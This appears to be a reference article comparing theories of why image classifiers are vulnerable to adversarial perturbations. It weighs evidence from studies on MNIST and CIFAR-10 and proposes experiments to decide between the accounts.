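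The result also changes the meaning of the separation theorem. The classifier that Yang and colleagues describe would score 100% on the benchmark, but only by keeping the original label at every point within the 8/255 budget. If an attack turned a horse into what everyone saw as a deer, the classifier would still have to label it "horse" to keep its perfect score, and a classifier that matched human judgement would be marked wrong.

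For the best CIFAR-10 network, this reduces the shortfall left to explain from 26 points to about 17, whether one compares 73.71% with 90.46% or 79.49% with 96.46%. It explains almost none of the fragility of standard networks, whose robust accuracy is close to zero. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations made on such networks barely affect people, so the altered pictures still fit their labels.

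Invalid images might also contribute to the loss of accuracy. Adversarial training keeps the original label for every image it creates, and Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that training attacks produce invalid images too. If an attack makes a horse look like a deer, the network is still trained to label it "horse", which could make it less accurate on ordinary deer. Nobody has measured how much this reduces accuracy.

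### Which versions of the accounts survive

Estimates of concentration were already evidence against the strong geometric claim at the usual perturbation budgets, and the best CIFAR-10 network is a counterexample. It misclassifies more than 6% of unaltered test images but resists strong attacks on nearly three-quarters of the test set. Human vision is weaker evidence against the claim, because nobody has directly attacked the human visual system. None of this refutes the weaker claim that every imperfect classifier has errors within some larger distance, and the results of Gaziv and colleagues are consistent with that claim.

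Proponents of the features account can no longer claim that robustness at this budget requires a large loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, though a smaller unavoidable loss remains possible. If photographs followed the distribution in Tsipras and colleagues' example, a network with 93.68% ordinary accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy could exist only if the strong feature were right at least 92% of the time. A classifier that used this feature alone would then have a robust accuracy of at least 92%, so the trade-off would explain at most 8 of the 26 percentage points by which the network falls short of perfect accuracy under attack.

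The central claim of the data, capacity and training accounts, that much better classifiers exist, could still be right. But a classifier can't be expected to reach 100% accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 and also agree with people about what each picture shows.

Researchers could test whether robustness lowers ordinary accuracy even with ample data by training pairs of identical networks on the same growing supply of images, one normally and one adversarially, at several perturbation sizes. If the difference in ordinary accuracy shrank to zero, the data would not force a loss of accuracy. If it levelled off above zero, the training method might still be the cause, but the features account would gain support, especially if the perturbations were too small to change what a picture shows. Choosing those sizes requires a larger human study, in which many independent people label attacked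 images from several robust networks with no time limit and without seeing the originals. Researchers could then measure robust accuracy using only the changes that don't alter people's labels.

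## Experiments meant to decide between the accounts

Most experiments described so far tested one account at a time. A result can decide between accounts only if they predict different outcomes, and few results meet this condition. The table compares nine outcomes with seven accounts. P means the outcome follows from the account, even if someone noticed this only later. A means the account allows the outcome without implying it, and O means the account implies the opposite. Each account appears in its strong form, as an explanation of the main cause of adversarial examples, though several proponents never claimed that much. The marks are matters of judgement.

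| Outcome | Linearity | Data | Geometry | Manifold | Features | Superposition | Training bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on one network often fool others | P | P | A | A | P | P | P |
| Fixed relabelling teaches a network the correct classes | A | A | A | A | P | A | A |
| Extra images help adversarial training | A | P | A | A | A | A | A |
| Standard training stays fragile with plentiful images | P | O | P | P | P | P | P |
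| Making networks more linear near the data makes them more robust | O | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| A CIFAR-10 network with 6% test error has 74% robust accuracy | A | A | O | A | A | A | A |
| Attacks still succeed after purification | A | A | A | O | A | A | A |
| Some perturbations fool a network but teach a new one nothing useful | A | A | A | A | O | A | A |
| Removing overlap between class directions leaves a network fragile | A | A | A | A | A | O | P |

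The first outcome can count in favor of five accounts, so it does little to distinguish between them. Six outcomes each contradict one account, but five of these provide little evidence about the other accounts. In all, 43 of the 63 marks are A. A crucial experiment between all seven accounts would produce a row with one P and six Os, but no row has this pattern.

An A does not show how probable the result was under an account. The relabelling result, for example, contradicted neither the features account nor the geometric one, but it was more probable under the features account.

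The training-bias account has no O, but this is only weak evidence for it. Its theorems cover simple networks and artificial data, so few results on photographs could contradict it.

### Studies of several causes

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) tested each of six suspected causes in a separate controlled experiment. The experiments used FGSM, a weak one-step attack, because a strong attack might have defeated every network and hidden the differences between them.

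The first three experiments used MNIST. One varied weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small. As the attack grew stronger, the accuracy curves for different amounts of weight decay crossed repeatedly, so smaller weights did not consistently protect the network, though they did make it less confident about attacked digits. Weight decay makes a network less steep rather than less linear, so this experiment did not test linearity directly.

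Because a classifier's probabilities must add up to 1, a network that rules out the correct digit has to move its confidence to the others. In another experiment, Li, Fan and colleagues removed this constraint by replacing the usual output with ten independent yes-or-no outputs. Confidence under attack fell. Accuracy was higher than with the usual output for changes below 0.1 per pixel and lower for larger ones.

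They then removed both suspected causes at once by replacing the last layer with units that compare the input with stored patterns. Accuracy under attack levelled off well above that of ordinary networks. But like RBF units, these units can have almost flat responses far from their stored patterns, so FGSM may simply have lacked a useful gradient.

The fourth experiment removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten small classifiers all consistently got wrong. A larger network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack than one trained on the full set or one trained after the same number of random deletions. This fits Nakkiran's finding that memorising wrong labels makes a network vulnerable to attack.

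In the fifth, networks became less robust as the number of MNIST digits they had to tell apart rose from two to ten, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. Superposition predicts this result, but it would also be expected simply because more digits give an attacker more wrong answers to choose from.

The last experiment compared three datasets, each with 11 classes and with 1,000 training images and 50 test images per class. The image size and network design were the same for all three.

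- Style classes contained photographs in their original form or with one of ten editing effects, so a picture was often closer to its own copies in other classes than to other pictures in its class.
- Content classes were ordinary ImageNet categories.
- Band classes were random pixels from 11 separate ranges of brightness.

The network for the bands was the most robust, and the network for styles was the least robust. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness. From the six experiments, Li, Fan and colleagues concluded that geometric factors tend to cause adversarial examples more directly, while statistical factors magnify the effect, especially the network's confidence in its mistakes.

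The evidence for this ranking is weak. "Geometry" here means the distance between classes relative to the spread within them, not concentration of measure. The average brightness of neighbouring bands differs by about 24 steps, so a classifier that measures average brightness can withstand any change of less than about 12 steps per value. Every account in the table would predict that the bands are easy. The study also did not measure all six causes on one scale, which a ranking requires.

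Li, Fan and colleagues propose a more useful rule for testing causes. If a defence removes a suspected cause and robustness rises, the defence may have worked for some other reason, so they argue that researchers should also strengthen the suspected cause and check that robustness falls. In their own comparison of bands, contents and styles, they both increased and decreased the distance between classes.

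Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, varied the number and size of the training images, the number of classes and the size of the network. With standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures, robustness first fell and then rose as they added images, including generated ones. They reported that attacks almost stopped working once there were enough images.

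If this were true robustness, it would support the strong data account against all its rivals. But the networks also became so confident that their gradients almost vanished. A network can mask its gradients without an added defence, although Sun and colleagues argued that the lack of one ruled out gradient masking. High confidence had also masked the gradients of one of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. The strongest attack in the 2019 study, whose loss is less affected by high confidence, began to fail only at larger training set sizes than the other attacks did. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 images to standard training, robust accuracy was 0%. The 2019 result therefore doesn't help decide between the accounts.

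Some regularities are too general to distinguish between the accounts. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, found that the error rate under attack grows as a power of the size of the perturbation. This held for linear classifiers, deep networks, adversarially trained networks, random data and networks trained on shuffled labels. They attributed the pattern to uncertainty in the networks' predictions rather than to high dimension, overfitting or linearity.

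Much the same pattern can arise under any of these accounts. An attack succeeds when it closes the gap between a network's two highest scores. If very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, and a small attack narrows the gap in proportion to the attack's size, the number of errors also grows in proportion to that size. The result with shuffled labels is more informative because those labels have no real connection with the images, which means a network can be fragile without any useful features to exploit.

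*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tested the geometric account on larger images in 2026. It used photographs of seeds and food, along with pictures from ten image generators, shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. The researchers trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, each on one image size.

They used smaller copies of the images to estimate the volume that each class occupies, by enclosing the class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of colour values grew, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes they studied. Yet attacks on the networks needed smaller changes per colour value as the images got larger, and this growing vulnerability doesn't follow from the theorem.

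The linear account predicts the direction of this result but overestimates its size. One test used an EfficientNet, a common image classifier, that compressed each seed photograph before classifying it. For 90% of the photographs, a typical per-pixel change of at most 1.4 brightness steps was enough to fool it at 64 pixels a side, and at most 0.7 steps at 400. The total L2 length of that change rose from 0.6 to 1.8, but it should have stayed about the same under the √n growth that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived. This isn't a clean test of the derivation, because the network had already been trained on ImageNet. The study doesn't establish whether the cause is the data's geometry or the design of the networks.

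### Whether different networks make the same mistakes

Goodfellow and colleagues tried to determine whether linearity or extreme nonlinearity explains adversarial examples by comparing the wrong answers of three classifiers. They made adversarial MNIST digits for a deep maxout network and showed them to a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network. When both classifiers in a comparison were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce a match 11% of the time.

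These percentages leave out the digits that the second classifier got right. Of all the digits that fooled the deep network, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer on 54.6% and the RBF network on 16.0%. Dividing these figures by the agreement rates shows that the linear classifier misclassified about 65% of those digits and the RBF network about 29%.

Under the linear account, deep networks resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce, which gives a reason for them to share a linear classifier's mistakes so often. Extreme nonlinearity gives no such reason, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries. The weaker agreement with the RBF network, the most nonlinear of the three, also fits the linear account.

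But some agreement would arise under any explanation, because certain digits look alike. A damaged 4 is more likely to pass for a 9 than for a 0. The RBF network also matched the linear classifier's wrong digit 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear, but similarity between digits could also explain it. If so, the linear account would have to explain only the further 30 percentage points of agreement between the deep network and the linear classifier. Comparing the classifiers' mistakes on unperturbed digits would have provided a baseline.

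The test also can't rule out shared features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to networks learning similar fragile features from similar data. Under their definition, the weighted sum of pixels in a linear classifier is a feature. The 84.6% agreement may therefore reflect a pattern in the digits that both classifiers learned, and the RBF network may have agreed less because it could not use that pattern in the same way. The two accounts would make different predictions about a fragile feature that a deep network can use but a linear classifier can't.

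Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a version of the manifold account in their 2014 paper. If networks fail because they never learn what natural inputs look like, a model trained to represent the inputs themselves might resist attack. They tested one such generative model, which misclassified 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and 97.5% of digits altered by FGSM at ε = 0.25. They concluded that being generative is not enough to make a model resistant, but allowed that another kind of generative training might help.

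### Why so few tests are decisive

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show which assumption was wrong. In research on adversarial examples, the main instrument is the attack used to measure robustness. Thermometer encoding seemed to support the linear account until a better attack broke the defense, and the rise in robustness that Sun and colleagues reported depends on attacks that relied on vanishing gradients.

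Supporters of an account can explain away the failure of a defence based on it by blaming how the defence was built. They can blame an imperfect model of natural images when purification fails, or the remaining linear layers when a nonlinear defence fails. Such replies are reasonable if they lead to a new test, such as purification on images whose manifold is known exactly.

Another difficulty is that a factor sufficient to cause adversarial examples may not be what causes them in ordinary networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a later version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that superposition is widespread as well as sufficient. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions. But attacks may not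 use superposition if some other weakness requires a smaller change. Similarly, the two-Gaussian model, the concentric spheres and the proofs about gradient descent show what can cause adversarial examples, but not what does cause them in networks trained on photographs.

Researchers also revise accounts after a failure. Critics usually criticize the strong versions, which claim that one cause explains everything. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, object to the linear account because multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, and to the manifold account because some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. Both objections refute the strong versions, but not weaker ones that say only that a factor contributes. Weakening an account in this way changes most of its Os in the table to As. The weaker version is more likely to be true, but it rules out less. The correction to the linear account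 was better because it predicted growth with √n instead of n, and an experiment could contradict that new figure.

Several causes may act at once, and how much each contributes can change with the perturbation limit and the network. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs specific to one network made up 0.2% of successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 8/255, but 36.6% of those on an adversarially trained one. Researchers could therefore reach very different conclusions about how much bugs matter, depending on which type of network they studied.

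When adversarial examples have several causes, removing one may have no visible effect. Suppose the nearest adversarial example of one kind is 2/255 from an image and the nearest of another kind is 4/255 away. Removing the first kind doubles the change that an attacker needs, but robust accuracy at 8/255 stays at zero. Similarly, when Crawford and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimisation, which mainly removes bugs, robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 but went from 0.7% to 0.6% at 8/255. Tests of causes should therefore measure the smallest successful change as well as robust accuracy at a fixed budget.

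### Tests that researchers have proposed but not run

Gorton and Lewis want to change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network and measure how its robustness changes. They had no way to do this, and the bottlenecks that Stevinson and colleagues used control only the last layer.

Salvatore and colleagues suggest that new training methods could reduce the dimension of the regions that a network assigns to each class. They compared only networks that others had already trained, none of them for this purpose. Reducing the dimension directly would be a useful experiment, but a failure to improve robustness would not refute their account, because they claim that low dimension is necessary for robustness, not that it is sufficient. A sharper test would be to train a network to be robust while keeping its class regions high-dimensional, since success would refute the account.

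Li, Fan and colleagues propose a generator that produces realistic datasets with any chosen ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them. It would replace their comparison of styles, contents and bands, which differ in many ways besides this ratio.

Li, Wang and colleagues, who regard non-robust features as shortcuts tied to one learning method, suggest adversarial training that combines several methods. They propose it as a defence, but it could also test their view. If the shortcuts differ between methods, a network trained by several methods should depend less on any of these shortcuts and be more robust than one trained by a single method with the same amount of computation.

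### Three feasible designs

The three designs below are this reference's own proposals.

**Unlimited generated images.** The BigGAN experiment of Gowal and colleagues showed that adversarial training can find a robust classifier for that generator's images. The new experiment would instead use standard training, with 50,000 to 100 million images from the same generator and networks of several widths. For each network, it would measure the average distance from a test image to the nearest adversarial example.

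**Paired patterns.** Researchers would divide CIFAR-10 into two groups of classes and either add or subtract each of two faint patterns in every image. Each pattern would change every colour value by 3 brightness steps. They would give the two patterns the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. Neither pattern alone predicts the group, so a linear classifier can't use them, but a deep network can. Reversing one pattern changes each colour value by 6 steps, which is within the usual budget of 8.

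Researchers would first have to check that both deep networks use the patterns, by reversing a pattern in unattacked images and seeing whether the networks' answers change. Otherwise the experiment can't test either account. They would then attack one deep network and test the perturbed images on the other and on a linear classifier.

One experiment would train networks from scratch on the same photographs in three forms: at 64 pixels a side, enlarged to 256 by copying each pixel into a block of 16, and at a true 256. Comparing the networks would show how much of the added vulnerability with larger images comes from having more inputs and how much from finer detail. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that copying pixels makes networks more vulnerable to very small attacks, so the new experiment should use attacks of ordinary size.

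The table gives the outcome each account would have to predict. "None" means that the account makes no clear prediction, so the experiment would not test it.

| Account | Unlimited generated images | Paired patterns | Copied pixels: change needed per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Networks stay fragile | Attacks fool the linear classifier about as often as the second deep network | Falls about fourfold in both large versions |
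| Data and capacity | Networks become robust as images and width increase | None | None |
| Geometry | Distance to the nearest error depends only on the error rate | None | Stays the same with copied pixels |
| Manifold | Networks stay fragile | Perturbations follow the patterns no more than random changes do | Falls with copied pixels |
| Features | Networks stay fragile | Attacks reverse a pattern and mostly fool only the deep network | Stays the same with copied pixels, falls with true detail |
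| Superposition | Only wide networks with less overlap become robust | None | None |
| Training bias | Networks stay fragile at every width | None | None |

The generated images would mainly test the data, geometric and superposition accounts, while the other two designs would distinguish between the linearity, features and manifold accounts. Supporters of each account should agree on the entries, including numerical thresholds, before anyone trains a network. They should also agree on the attacks, and give an outside group a fixed period to find stronger ones before anyone scores the result.
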